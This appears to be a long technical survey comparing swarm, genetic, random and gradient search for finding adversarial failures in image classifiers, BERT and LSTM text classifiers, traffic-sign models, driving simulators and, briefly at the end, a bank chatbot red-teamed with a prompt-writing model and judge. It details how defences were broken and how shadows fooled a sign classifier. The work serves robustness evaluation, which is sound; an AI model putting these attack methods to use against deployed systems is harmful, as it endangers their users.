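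Neither paper compares its swarm with random search or a simple hill climb, so the high success rates don't show that moving the candidates as a swarm helped. The classifiers may have been easy to fool. Cao and colleagues do list results for GenAttack, an earlier attack that uses a genetic algorithm. When the goal was a particular wrong label on CIFAR-10, GenAttack succeeded in 98.1% of cases, ABCAttack in 82.3% and AdversarialPSO in 72.0%. GenAttack used more queries than ABCAttack (1,360 against 851) but far fewer than AdversarialPSO (6,512).

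### Square Attack, a search with one candidate

Square Attack keeps a single candidate and changes one square patch at a time. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) call it random search, but each change builds on earlier successful ones, so it is closer to hill climbing than to independent random draws.

At each step, the program chooses a square at a random position, pushes its colour values to the edge of the allowed range and queries the classifier. It keeps the new image if this lowers

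L = f(y) − max f(k)

where f(y) is the classifier's output for the correct class and the maximum runs over all other classes. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives this formula. When L falls below zero, another class ranks first and the search has found a failure.

The squares shrink on a preset schedule, so the search makes broad changes first and finer ones later. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) points out that every step uses the maximum permitted change. If the score is roughly linear in each colour value within the bound, the best value is always one of the two limits, and trying values in between wastes queries on weaker changes. Solid squares suit image classifiers because many of them process small patches of neighbouring pixels together.

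On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the best recent attack of the same kind. Their method used no population and no exchange of information between candidates.

In *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020) compared Square Attack with four other methods on the same images and with the same query limits. Each attack had to make the model output a specific wrong label. On CIFAR-10, they ran 900 attacks for each perturbation bound, with up to 3,000 queries per attack. On ImageNet, they allowed up to 15,000 queries per attack.

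Two of the competitors did well. The Parsimonious attack starts with every colour value at its lower limit and switches groups of them to the upper limit when this improves the score. The other attack uses an optimiser called BOBYQA, which fits a simple formula to recent scores and moves to the point where the formula predicts the best result. Ughi and colleagues attacked both ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, whose training data had included attacked images.

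| Classifier and limits | Square | Parsimonious | BOBYQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, bound 0.05, 1,000 queries | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, bound 0.05, 3,000 queries | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training, bound 0.1, 15,000 queries | 7% | 33% | 24% |

Square Attack did best on ordinary networks, but on the defended ImageNet classifier it found less than a quarter as many failures as Parsimonious. A tester who runs only Square Attack could therefore conclude that a defended model is much safer than it is. When Ughi and colleagues allowed changes to only 1,000 pixels of each CIFAR-10 photograph, BOBYQA did best at small bounds.

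GenAttack, a genetic algorithm and the only population search in the comparison, had the lowest success rate in nearly every setting. In Cao and colleagues' figures, it succeeded more often than ABCAttack and AdversarialPSO on CIFAR-10. Together, the two comparisons suggest that these swarm attacks would also have succeeded less often than Square Attack on an ordinary network. The inference is weak because the networks, images and query limits differed, and a direct test on the same photographs would be more convincing.

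### Seven optimisers on the same photographs

Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven optimisers using the same score and search space: a genetic algorithm, differential evolution, three versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings (JADE, SADE and SHADE), the grey wolf optimiser, and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages of other candidates. Each had a population of 500 and ran for up to 500 rounds, or about 250,000 queries per photograph. All used the default settings of a public software library.

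The seven did not include particle swarm, the bee colony or the firefly algorithm. The closest to these is the grey wolf optimiser, which Camacho-Villalón and colleagues class as a variant of particle swarm. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.2, first without a size penalty and then with a penalty weight of 0.1. The last column is the average time to the first success with the penalty, counting only successful searches.

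| Optimiser | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Rounds to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 97% | 4.2 |
| SHADE | 56% | 90% | 15.4 |
| JADE | 55% | 82% | 6.2 |
| Differential evolution | 60% | 74% | 5.4 |
| SADE | 56% | 66% | 4.8 |
| Grey wolf | 10% | 62% | 9.4 |
| INFO | 53% | 53% | 1.0 |

The numbers in the last column make sense only as rounds of 500 queries, although Zarzecki and Arabas describe them as single queries. If the genetic algorithm had needed only 4.2 queries on average, nearly all its successes would have come from the random candidates that every method starts with, and the methods could not have differed as much as they did. In rounds, 4.2 is about 2,100 queries and 15.4 is about 7,700.

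Without the penalty, every success came in the first round, so six of the seven methods needed only about 500 random changes and one move to flip the label on 53% to 60% of the photographs. The grey wolf method flipped 10%, which is consistent with how its first move works. That move replaces the random candidates with averages of good ones, and averaging random changes makes them smaller.

The searches without a penalty may not have lasted much longer than one round. With the penalty, the genetic algorithm finished with an average score of 2.63. The penalty is about 3.8 for changes of the size that Zarzecki and Arabas report, so −log p must have been about 6.4, and the probability of the correct class about 0.002. Without the penalty, the score depended only on this probability, yet the final score of 1.69 corresponds to a probability of about 0.18. A search of 500 rounds should not have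 ended with a probability so much higher than the penalized search reached.

The size of the grey wolf algorithm's changes also suggests that its search was planned for a single round. The algorithm averages three positions, each near one of the three best candidates, and adds random offsets that shrink to zero by the last planned round. If the offsets are zero, averaging three unrelated random changes gives a typical size of one third of the bound, or 0.067 per colour value. The successful changes measured 0.066. In the first round of a 500-round search, the offsets would still be close to their largest, so the changes would be bigger. A search planned for a single round would also explain the low success rate.

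The rise from 10% to 62% for the grey wolf, and from 57% to 97% for the genetic algorithm, may therefore come partly from a longer search. Repeating the comparison with and without the penalty, while checking that both searches run for the same number of rounds, would show whether it does.

With the penalty, the genetic algorithm went far beyond what its random start could achieve, while the grey wolf optimizer reached 62%, only slightly above the 53% to 60% that the other methods reached in one round. INFO did not improve after its first round.

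Random search with the full budget would have been a useful comparison, though its returns diminish quickly. If the scores of random changes follow a bell curve, the best of 500 is about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 250,000 is about 4.6. Using 500 times as many queries therefore gets random search only about 50% further above the average. A search that keeps and combines good changes isn't limited in this way, so some kind of learning, though not necessarily a swarm, probably helps at large budgets.

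The tests used few photographs. Zarzecki and Arabas say they ran each method 100 times per photograph, but every success rate on CIFAR-10 is a multiple of 1/77, as if each of 77 photographs counted once. With 77 cases, a rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The ImageNet rates are all multiples of 5%, which implies 20 photographs. With a bound of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the genetic algorithm and the grey wolf optimizer succeeded on 90% of these and all four versions of differential evolution on 80%, a difference of two photographs.

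The ranking also depended on the penalty weight. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.1, the genetic algorithm had a success rate of 61% and the grey wolf optimiser 32% when the weight was 0.1. When the weight was 100, the genetic algorithm's rate was 34% and the grey wolf's was 65%. At that higher weight, the grey wolf had the highest success rate of all seven optimisers but the worst average score, while INFO had the best score and the lowest success rate. With so heavy a penalty, a good score mostly meant a small change. It is therefore better to rank methods by the failures they find and use the best score only as a diagnostic.

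### Methods that favour the centre of the search space

A method can also win comparisons on artificial test functions because of where the functions' best points lie. Many popular test functions have their best point at the centre of the search space, where every coordinate is zero. A program that shrinks its candidates towards zero will reach that point without using the scores. If it halves every coordinate in each round, a coordinate that starts at 100 falls below one ten-millionth in 30 rounds. If the best point were at 20, the same program would go past it.

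Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested 90 methods for this weakness. He ran each method on 13 functions with 30 coordinates, allowing up to 50,000 evaluations per run and averaging over 20 runs. He then shifted each function by 10% of its range and ran the methods again. Such a small shift should make little difference, so he classed a method as centre-biased if the geometric mean of its errors across the functions grew more than tenfold.

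Of the 90 methods, 47 were centre-biased, the earliest from 2012. The grey wolf optimizer's error grew by a factor of about 889,000. The factors for particle swarm, the firefly algorithm and the bee colony algorithm were 0.97, 1.18 and 1.29, so these three did not show the bias.

A method can pass the test and still perform poorly. On a simple bowl-shaped function, before any move, the bee colony's average error was about 5,200, compared with 0.04 for differential evolution.

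In an image attack, the centre of the search space is the original photograph, which the classifier gets right. A centre-biased search can therefore get a good score by keeping the size penalty low while moving away from failures. When each setting runs from 0 to 1, as rotation and darkening did earlier, the centre is instead a moderately rotated, moderately dark photograph. If the only known failure is there, a centre-biased search will find it very quickly and may miss failures near the edges. Before using an unfamiliar algorithm, a tester can repeat Kůdela's check on artificial functions without querying the model under test.

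### Text classifiers

Yoo and colleagues compared particle swarm with simpler searches on text. They attacked two kinds of language model, BERT and the older LSTM, using long Yelp reviews, short film comments, and pairs of sentences in which the model judges whether one follows from the other. They used up to three search spaces for each combination of model and text source, and within each space every method had the same substitutes, constraints and score.

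The simpler searches work as follows.

- **Greedy search** tries every permitted single-word change, keeps the best one and repeats.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps the best few texts at each step, up to eight in these tests.
- **Word importance ranking** first estimates how much each word matters, for example by deleting it and recording the change in the score. It then replaces the words one by one in that order.

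The particle swarm search used a population of 60 and ran for up to 20 rounds. Before moving a candidate, the program generates every permitted single-word change to it and picks one. For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, one move takes up to 100 queries and one round of the swarm takes up to 6,000. At that rate, a budget of 10,000 queries would run out before the swarm finished its second round. On the same sentence, greedy search takes 100 queries per step and beam search with a beam of eight takes 800.

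With no query limit, particle swarm succeeded 1.2 percentage points more often than beam search on average and used 6.3 times as many queries. Including one extreme case would raise that ratio to 10.8. Particle swarm's largest gain came when Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
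|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking (masking words) | 55.3% | 232 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Nearly all of particle swarm's advantage came from the long reviews. Its lead over beam search averaged 2.8 percentage points across the six comparisons on Yelp. Across the nine on shorter texts (film comments and sentence pairs), it averaged 0.1 points, so the additional queries made almost no difference there. Long texts have far more possible combinations, so there is more for a wide search to find.

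Particle swarm compared less favourably under a query limit. Yoo and colleagues measured success at budgets of up to 20,000 queries for each Yelp review and 3,000 for each shorter text. On the reviews and film comments, word importance ranking did well with very few queries, but greedy and beam search overtook it as the budget grew. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm lagged behind. On the sentence pairs, ranking the words first wasn't worth the queries it took. They recommend beam search for short texts and word importance ranking for long ones, with particle swarm as an option when the number of queries doesn't matter.

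Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, asked whether these tests needed a sophisticated search. One of their baselines goes through the words in random order, swaps each for a random permitted substitute and keeps the swap if the score improves. It stops when the label flips or it reaches a limit. The table gives their results for BERT on the film comments, with the average number of queries in brackets.

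| Constraints | Random swaps | Greedy search | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.3% (15) | 20.6% (35) | 22.0% (2,456) |
| None | 98.7% (16) | 100% (1,112) | 100% (4,010) |

Under strict constraints, random swaps achieved about four fifths of particle swarm's success rate with less than a hundredth of the queries, mainly because there was very little to search. Berger and colleagues calculated that words had 0.72 permitted substitutes on average, and most had none. At that rate, a 20-word comment would have five or six words that could change, with two or three substitutes each. This gives roughly 1,200 versions, so trying all of them would take fewer queries than particle swarm used on average.

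Without constraints, almost any set of changes flipped the label, which was the opposite problem. Random swaps also had an advantage in the comparison because they could change the same word several times, while the other methods could change it only once. Without constraints, random swaps altered 37.5% of the words in a successful text, compared with 10.5% for particle swarm, so more of their texts may have lost their original meaning and not be real failures.

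Berger and colleagues conclude that such tests are too easy or too restricted to show which search is better. Their argument is convincing for the short texts they studied, but they did not test the long reviews on which particle swarm had its clearest lead. In the WordNet comparison, particle swarm must have succeeded on at least 7.6% of the reviews where beam search failed. This is the best evidence in these studies that a swarm can find failures a simpler search misses.

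Part of that lead may come from the larger number of queries. Doubling the beam width from four to eight roughly doubled the queries and raised success from 65.9% to 67.3%. If each further doubling added the same amount, a beam search with particle swarm's query budget would succeed on about 69.5% of the reviews, about 5 points below particle swarm's 74.9%.

Comparing the swarm with repeated local searches would be a harder test. Yoo and colleagues also ran a version of word importance ranking that takes the words in random order, and it succeeded on 53.9% of the same reviews with 118 queries on average. Particle swarm's 28,971 queries would cover about 245 such searches of each review, each with a different order. All of these searches would fail on some reviews, but a tester should run this comparison before choosing the swarm.

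## Failures that gradient attacks miss

A tester who has a model's weights can run a gradient attack, which is usually the fastest way to find failures in an image classifier. The attack can still miss a failure if the gradient gives no useful direction, if part of the system has no derivative, or if the attack stops at a local optimum. A search that needs only outputs can help in each case, but it doesn't have to be a swarm search.

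### Hidden gradients

*Gradient masking* means that following a model's gradient doesn't lead to failures that exist nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause it. Some defences round or otherwise process the input so that the derivative is missing or wrong. Others change the input at random, so the gradient varies from one query to the next. A third group runs a very long chain of calculations, in which the derivative shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

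Masking can also arise without any defence, through rounding in ordinary software. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and then converts the scores to probabilities p. For the loss −log p_y, where y is the correct class, the gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the other classes. Suppose there are only two classes and the raw score for "dog" is 110 higher than the one for "cat". The probability of "cat" is then about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. The software records 0 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", both terms become exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

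Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this problem in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a ballot bubble. In a small network with no defence, the gradient was zero at the attack's first step for all 500 filled-in bubbles they tested. In a larger network, also without a defence, it was zero for all 500 filled-in and all 500 empty bubbles.

They overcame the problem by changing the loss. Their version adapts one that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed for classifiers with more than two classes:

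−(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_w is the highest raw score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest raw scores overall. Multiplying every raw score by ten doesn't change the loss, so a very confident model's large scores alone can't flatten it.

A swarm working from the returned probabilities would have struggled on the same ballots, because the model would have returned a probability of 1 for the correct class after any small change to the image, so every change would have scored the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some forms of masking also stop gradient-free attacks that rely on the model's confidence.

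Gradient-free search is more useful when the score changes in small jumps. JPEG compression, for example, rounds the numbers that describe an image, so a score that would otherwise change smoothly can stay flat and then jump. The derivative is zero on the flat parts, but comparing the scores of two images several jumps apart shows in which direction the score rises.

### How gradient-free attacks exposed weak defences

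Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a method called SPSA to make such comparisons. Like the noise method of Ilyas and colleagues, it estimates a gradient from random changes to the whole image, but it queries the model with each pattern both added and subtracted. The estimate is

g = v · [f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)] / 2δ

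where x is the image, f is the score, δ is the size of the change and every entry of v is either +1 or −1. The attack averages this over several patterns and moves a single candidate.

The table shows what stronger attacks did to four defences. Accuracy is the share of images that the model still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Stronger attack |
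|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend, which adjusts images to look more typical | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| A network that removes suspicious noise | 75% | 0% | Gradient attack on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | Gradient attack averaged over the randomness |

The earlier attacks computed their input changes on a substitute for the defended model. Two of the defences failed when Uesato and colleagues ran an ordinary gradient attack on the real system, so only the other two results show that gradient-free search helped.

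A gradient attack could break PixelDefend too. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally to get the model's output, but computed the derivative as if the adjustment step left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient was approximate, but it still cut accuracy to 9%, compared with 10% for SPSA at nearly the same bound. They found masked gradients in seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and their repaired gradient attacks broke six completely and one partly.

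Uesato and colleagues also tried two other gradient-free methods and considered the choice between them "relatively unimportant". They did not test a swarm, but their results give little reason to expect that one is needed to deal with masking. A gradient-free search that takes little compute can reveal the problem, and the tester can then repair the gradient.

Carlini and colleagues recommend using gradient-free attacks to check for gradient masking. A gradient attack with full access to the model should almost always do better than a gradient-free one, so it is strong evidence of masking if it does worse. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as 100,000 random changes finding a failure that a gradient attack misses, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on the size of its changes.

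### What Square Attack added to a mixed test suite

Croce and Hein combined three gradient attacks with Square Attack, the one-candidate search from the previous section, in a suite called AutoAttack. They ran it on about 50 defended models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them under attack. It omits one of the gradient attacks, but the last column counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeded.

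| Classifier | Gradient attack, standard loss | Gradient attack, scale-free loss | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs A | 61.74% | 59.54% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Photographs B | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Photographs C | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Photographs D | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Handwritten digits | 94.05% | 93.56% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

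On Classifier B, Square Attack broke far more photographs than the gradient attack with the standard loss, but a gradient attack with a different loss broke all of them. Comparing only the first two attacks could wrongly suggest that gradients are no use on this model.

The main results cover 37 models that classify photographs. Square Attack beat the gradient attack with the standard loss on seven of them. The gradient attack with the scale-free loss beat Square Attack on six of those seven, but it used more computation because it made nine runs per image, each aimed at a different wrong label.

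Classifier D is the exception, since Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient attack lowered it to 32.34%. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine models that classify handwritten digits, with a lead of up to 5.6 percentage points. Gradient-free search therefore found failures that these gradient attacks missed, though Square Attack does not use a swarm.

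Models that behave randomly are harder for Square Attack. On one randomised defence, accuracy was 82% without an attack, 79% under Square Attack and 49% under the gradient attack with the standard loss. Croce and Hein had adjusted both attacks for the randomness by averaging 20 evaluations at each step. The same noise would affect the scores that a swarm search relies on.

### Recent cases of masking

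Gradient masking still misleads evaluations. A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, then improved a gradient attack in stages (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*).

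| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, with a simple average in place of the rule for combining layers | 32.6% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

The largest single gain came from replacing the rule for combining layers, which had hidden the gradient. Zhang and colleagues used the replacement only to find changes to the images, then tested the changed images on the original defence. They did not need a population search.

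Masking can appear in models with no obvious obstacle to a gradient attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in a fully differentiable model, caused by a small network placed in front of the classifier. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing defences, reports that incorrect derivatives have made defences that clean up images with a diffusion model look stronger than they are. It concludes that no single procedure yet covers fixed, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

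A defence can survive gradient attacks without masking its gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One clearly masked its gradient and did badly against adapted attacks. The versions that produced the most realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy, and attacks using their true gradients were generally the best or nearly the best.

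Defenders can also mislead a gradient-free search by altering the scores that the model returns. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests a defence that distorts the scores in a consistent direction. Repeating queries and averaging the scores removes random noise but not a consistent distortion. The distortion would also mislead a swarm that ranks its candidates by those scores. A tester who suspects such a defence can check by running an attack that uses only the final label.

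### The 2019 attack on distilled networks

Researchers sometimes cite an attack on *defensive distillation* as evidence for swarm search. This defence trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities, with the raw scores divided by a number called the temperature. Removing the division after training makes the scores much larger, which can push the gradient towards zero.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A Black-Box Attack on Neural Networks Based on Swarm Evolutionary Algorithm*, attacked networks distilled at a temperature of 10. Despite the title, they used a genetic algorithm. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it ran for 200 rounds with 200 candidates, or about 40,000 queries per photograph. It succeeded every time when any wrong label counted, and 99.89% of the time when it had to produce a particular wrong label.

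A gradient attack had already broken this defence. The paper's comparison includes Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack, which also succeeded on 100% of distilled models and made smaller changes. On photographs, the changes averaged 0.60 in size for the gradient attack and 1.26 for the genetic algorithm. The two attacks may not have run on the same networks, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

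Liu, Luo and colleagues suggest that their attack worked because the algorithm is random and produces a different image each time. That can't be the whole explanation, since the gradient attack succeeded without using a random population. Their result shows that black-box access was enough to break distillation, but not that distilled networks have failures that gradient attacks miss.

### Systems without derivatives

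Some systems include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, a yes-or-no test or a physics simulator. If the step changes its input only slightly, the tester can often use the approximation that worked on PixelDefend. This approximation is harder to use when the search controls something other than pixels, such as the position of a shadow.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used particle swarm optimisation to find shadows that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. Each candidate is a triangle, defined by the coordinates of its corners. The program darkens the part of the sign inside the triangle and queries the classifier. The candidate's score improves as the probability of the correct sign falls. If a search fails, the program restarts the swarm, up to five runs in total.

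Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate gradients from queries, but the estimates kept vanishing or exploding. They think this happened because the triangle's corners have whole-number coordinates and each pixel is either inside or outside the triangle. Moving a corner slightly may leave every pixel unchanged, while moving it a little further may darken a whole row.

| Classifier | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
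|---|---|---|
| US signs | 98.23% | 91 |
| German signs | 90.47% | 127 |
| US signs, retrained with random shadows | About 59% | 850 |
| German signs, retrained with random shadows | About 74% | 465 |

The attack also worked on a real sign. Zhong and colleagues used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph speed limit sign and filmed it from an approaching camera. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 96% of them as a 35 mph limit.

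These results show that the search works, but they include no comparison with random search. If 1% of all triangles fool the classifier, random search needs 100 queries on average, which is close to what the swarm used on the original classifiers. The retrained classifiers would make a better test. For random search to match the swarm's averages there, about 0.12% of triangles would have to fool the US sign classifier and about 0.22% the German one.

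Zhong and colleagues take the small benefit of extra runs as evidence that particle swarm works well. On the German signs, going from 10 runs to 100 raised success only from 91.76% to 93.22%. But any search would gain little from extra runs once it had found most of the signs that a triangle can make the model misread.

Describing a triangle by its corners also creates a difficulty for a swarm, because the same triangle appears at six points in the search space, one for each order of its corners. If two particles represent the same good triangle with the corners in different orders, the point halfway between them can be the triangle that joins the midpoints of its sides. The smaller triangle has a quarter of the area and may not fool the classifier. Listing the corners in a fixed order, such as from left to right, would reduce the problem.

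### Searching for dangerous driving scenarios

A driving test in a simulator also has relatively few settings, such as the starting positions and speeds of other cars. The simulator runs the driving software and records what happens. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, give each scenario the score

- −d if the cars don't collide, where d is the shortest distance between them in metres
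- v/2 if they do, where v is their relative speed at impact in metres per second.

A near miss at three metres scores −3, one at one metre scores −1, and a collision at ten metres per second scores 5. A search can therefore make progress before it finds a collision.

Most published searches of this kind use genetic algorithms, not swarms. *PAFOT* (2024) compared two of them, PAFOT and the earlier AV-Fuzzer, with random testing on the same stretch of road. AV-Fuzzer produced 2,438 collision scenarios and PAFOT produced 1,543 more. Random testing found the fewest unsafe scenarios in each of ten runs. But PAFOT also generated the most scenarios in total, so part of its lead may come from running more tests.

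*CORTEX-AVD* (2025) used a fairer design. Its genetic algorithm ran 30 generations of 100 scenarios, and random sampling got the same 3,000 simulations.

The number of collisions can also exaggerate how much a search has found, because hundreds of them may be slight variations on one crash. Javanmardi and colleagues address this with niching in a genetic algorithm. Standard niching groups scenarios by their settings, but theirs compares the angles between the cars at the most dangerous moment, because scenarios with different starting speeds can end in nearly the same crash. A tester could use the same measure to group the failures a swarm finds.

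Searches that rely on simulations can test far fewer inputs than searches that query a model with images. In tests of Baidu's Apollo driving software, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) limited its genetic algorithm to 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, or 33 minutes in total. Repeating whole experiments takes far longer. *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) used nearly 180 machine-days to repeat each of its experiments ten times, and the preferred 30 repeats were not feasible.

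### Why a few settings suit a swarm better than pixels

A gradient saves the most queries when the input has many values. For a photograph with 3,072 colour values, one backward pass replaces more than 3,000 queries. When the input has only six settings, a tester can measure the effect of each one with six extra queries, so a gradient would save little even if the system had one.

Swarms also search small spaces more thoroughly. In the earlier bee-colony example, each source got about 0.13 trials per colour value. With the same budget and six settings, each source would get about 67 trials per setting. Rass and colleagues found that a swarm of three particles could optimise only seven coordinates of a simple bowl-shaped function, which would be enough for the corner coordinates of a triangle but not for the pixels of a photograph.

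With very few settings, a full grid search may be enough. Trying ten values for each of three settings takes 1,000 simulations, or less than three hours at ten seconds each. Six settings would take a million simulations, or about 116 days. A swarm makes most sense when a full grid is too large but the swarm's population can still cover the space.

Simulations are slow, but they can run in parallel. Suppose the tester has 40 machines and 4,000 simulations to run. A swarm of 40 candidates, 40 separate hill climbs, or a random search could finish them in about 17 minutes. A single hill climber would take 11 hours because it needs each result before choosing the next scenario. Moving the swarm's candidates takes negligible time compared with the simulations.

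Other methods are better suited to testing with very few simulations. With 200 simulations, a swarm of 40 has only four rounds after scoring its starting positions. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test, so it can learn from every simulation. *Realistic Safety-critical Scenarios Search for Autonomous Driving System via Behavior Tree* (2023) says that researchers turned from it to genetic algorithms because it scales badly to many dimensions. This matters little with six settings, so Bayesian optimisation is worth including in the comparison.

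### Gradient attacks that stop at a local optimum

A gradient can be accurate and still lead to a local optimum. The simplest remedy is to run the attack again from another starting point. The tester can also use larger steps at first, to get past small peaks.

Croce and Hein found that projected gradient descent with a fixed step size often stopped improving too early. Their version starts with steps twice the size of the bound. When progress slows, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. With the scale-free loss, average accuracy under attack across 43 models was 50.47% for the best fixed-step method they tested and 48.53% for theirs. The better gradient attack found some failures that the fixed-step attack had missed.

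Gradient-free methods can also miss a small peak, because they compare points some distance apart. Uesato and colleagues tested whether this matters on an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy was 47% under the gradient attack and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images.

The AutoAttack results for classifier A are similar. The best gradient attack left 59.54% accuracy, and adding the three other attacks, including Square Attack, lowered this to 59.53%, which is one more failure among 10,000 test photographs. Another model's original evaluation had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and its result was within 0.03 percentage points of AutoAttack's. Different attacks find almost the same failures on models like these, so a swarm can add little.

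### Counting failures that only one method finds

The case-by-case comparison described earlier for greedy search also shows whether a swarm adds anything to a gradient attack, as long as both methods have the same inputs and bounds. Overall success rates are not enough to show this, because a swarm with a lower rate might still find failures that the gradient attack misses, and a swarm's higher rate might be due to a fault in the gradient attack.

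Suppose the tester tries both on 1,000 photographs, with these invented results.

| | Swarm succeeds | Swarm fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient attack succeeds** | 515 | 105 | 620 |
| **Gradient attack fails** | 25 | 355 | 380 |
| **Total** | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The swarm breaks 25 photographs that gradient attacks miss, so using both methods raises the total from 620 to 645. Gradient attacks might still be able to break those 25, because both methods depend partly on luck.

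Suppose 100 of the photographs are borderline, and each method has an independent 50% chance of breaking each one in a single run. On average, both methods would break 25, only the swarm would break 25, only the gradient attack would break 25, and neither would break the other 25. The photographs that only the swarm broke could therefore all be borderline ones, even if the swarm had no special ability to find failures that gradient attacks miss.

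A second gradient run with new random starting points is therefore the necessary control. In this example, the first run missed 50 borderline photographs. A second would break about 25 of them, as many as the swarm did, including about half of the ones the swarm broke. After five extra gradient runs, fewer than one of the swarm's 25 would remain unbroken on average.

The extra runs should get at least as much computing time as the swarm. Each gradient step needs a backward pass as well as a query, so counting steps as queries would favour the gradient attack. If the gradient attack still misses the swarm's photographs, further tests can show why.

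| What breaks the remaining photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More gradient runs from new starting points | The first run stopped at a local optimum |
| A gradient attack with another loss or a repaired derivative | The gradient was hidden |
| Square Attack or repeated hill climbs | Gradient-free search helps, but a swarm isn't necessary |
| Only the swarm, in several runs with new seeds | The swarm's way of moving probably helps |

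The tester also has to check that both methods respected the bound. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack on the ensemble defence had a bug that allowed changes at least ten times too large. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that the changes were up to 20 times too large and attributes the original finding of near-zero accuracy to the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program. A similar bug in a swarm search could easily make it appear to find failures that no gradient attack could reach.

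The full comparison requires access to the model's weights. A tester with only black-box access can ask the model's owner to run the gradient attacks, or can run the comparison on a similar open model, though results from that model may not carry over to the original.

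## Searching for failures in chat models

A program can directly change the few settings of a driving scenario, but a chat model takes free text, and most random changes to a prompt only make it unreadable. Testers therefore often search over descriptions of prompts and have a second language model write a prompt from each description.

Suppose a bank wants to check that its customer-service chatbot never promises a refund. The tester lists six moods for the customer, five products and four message lengths, which gives 120 combinations. A candidate is one choice from each list, such as an impatient customer with a short question about a credit card. The *writing model* turns the candidate into a message, the chatbot replies, and a judge scores the reply from 0 for a clear refusal to 5 for a firm promise. A swarm can then copy options from high-scoring candidates to others, as in the searches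 over categories described earlier.

A graded judge helps because it can rank replies that come close to a failure. But if the chatbot refuses every message, every message gets the same score. The lists also limit what the search can find. If the chatbot promises refunds only to customers who mention a bereavement, and no list includes bereavement, the search will find this failure only if the writing model happens to mention one.

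The score is noisier than an image score because the chatbot's replies vary, the writing model may phrase the same combination differently each time, and the judge may rate the same answer differently.

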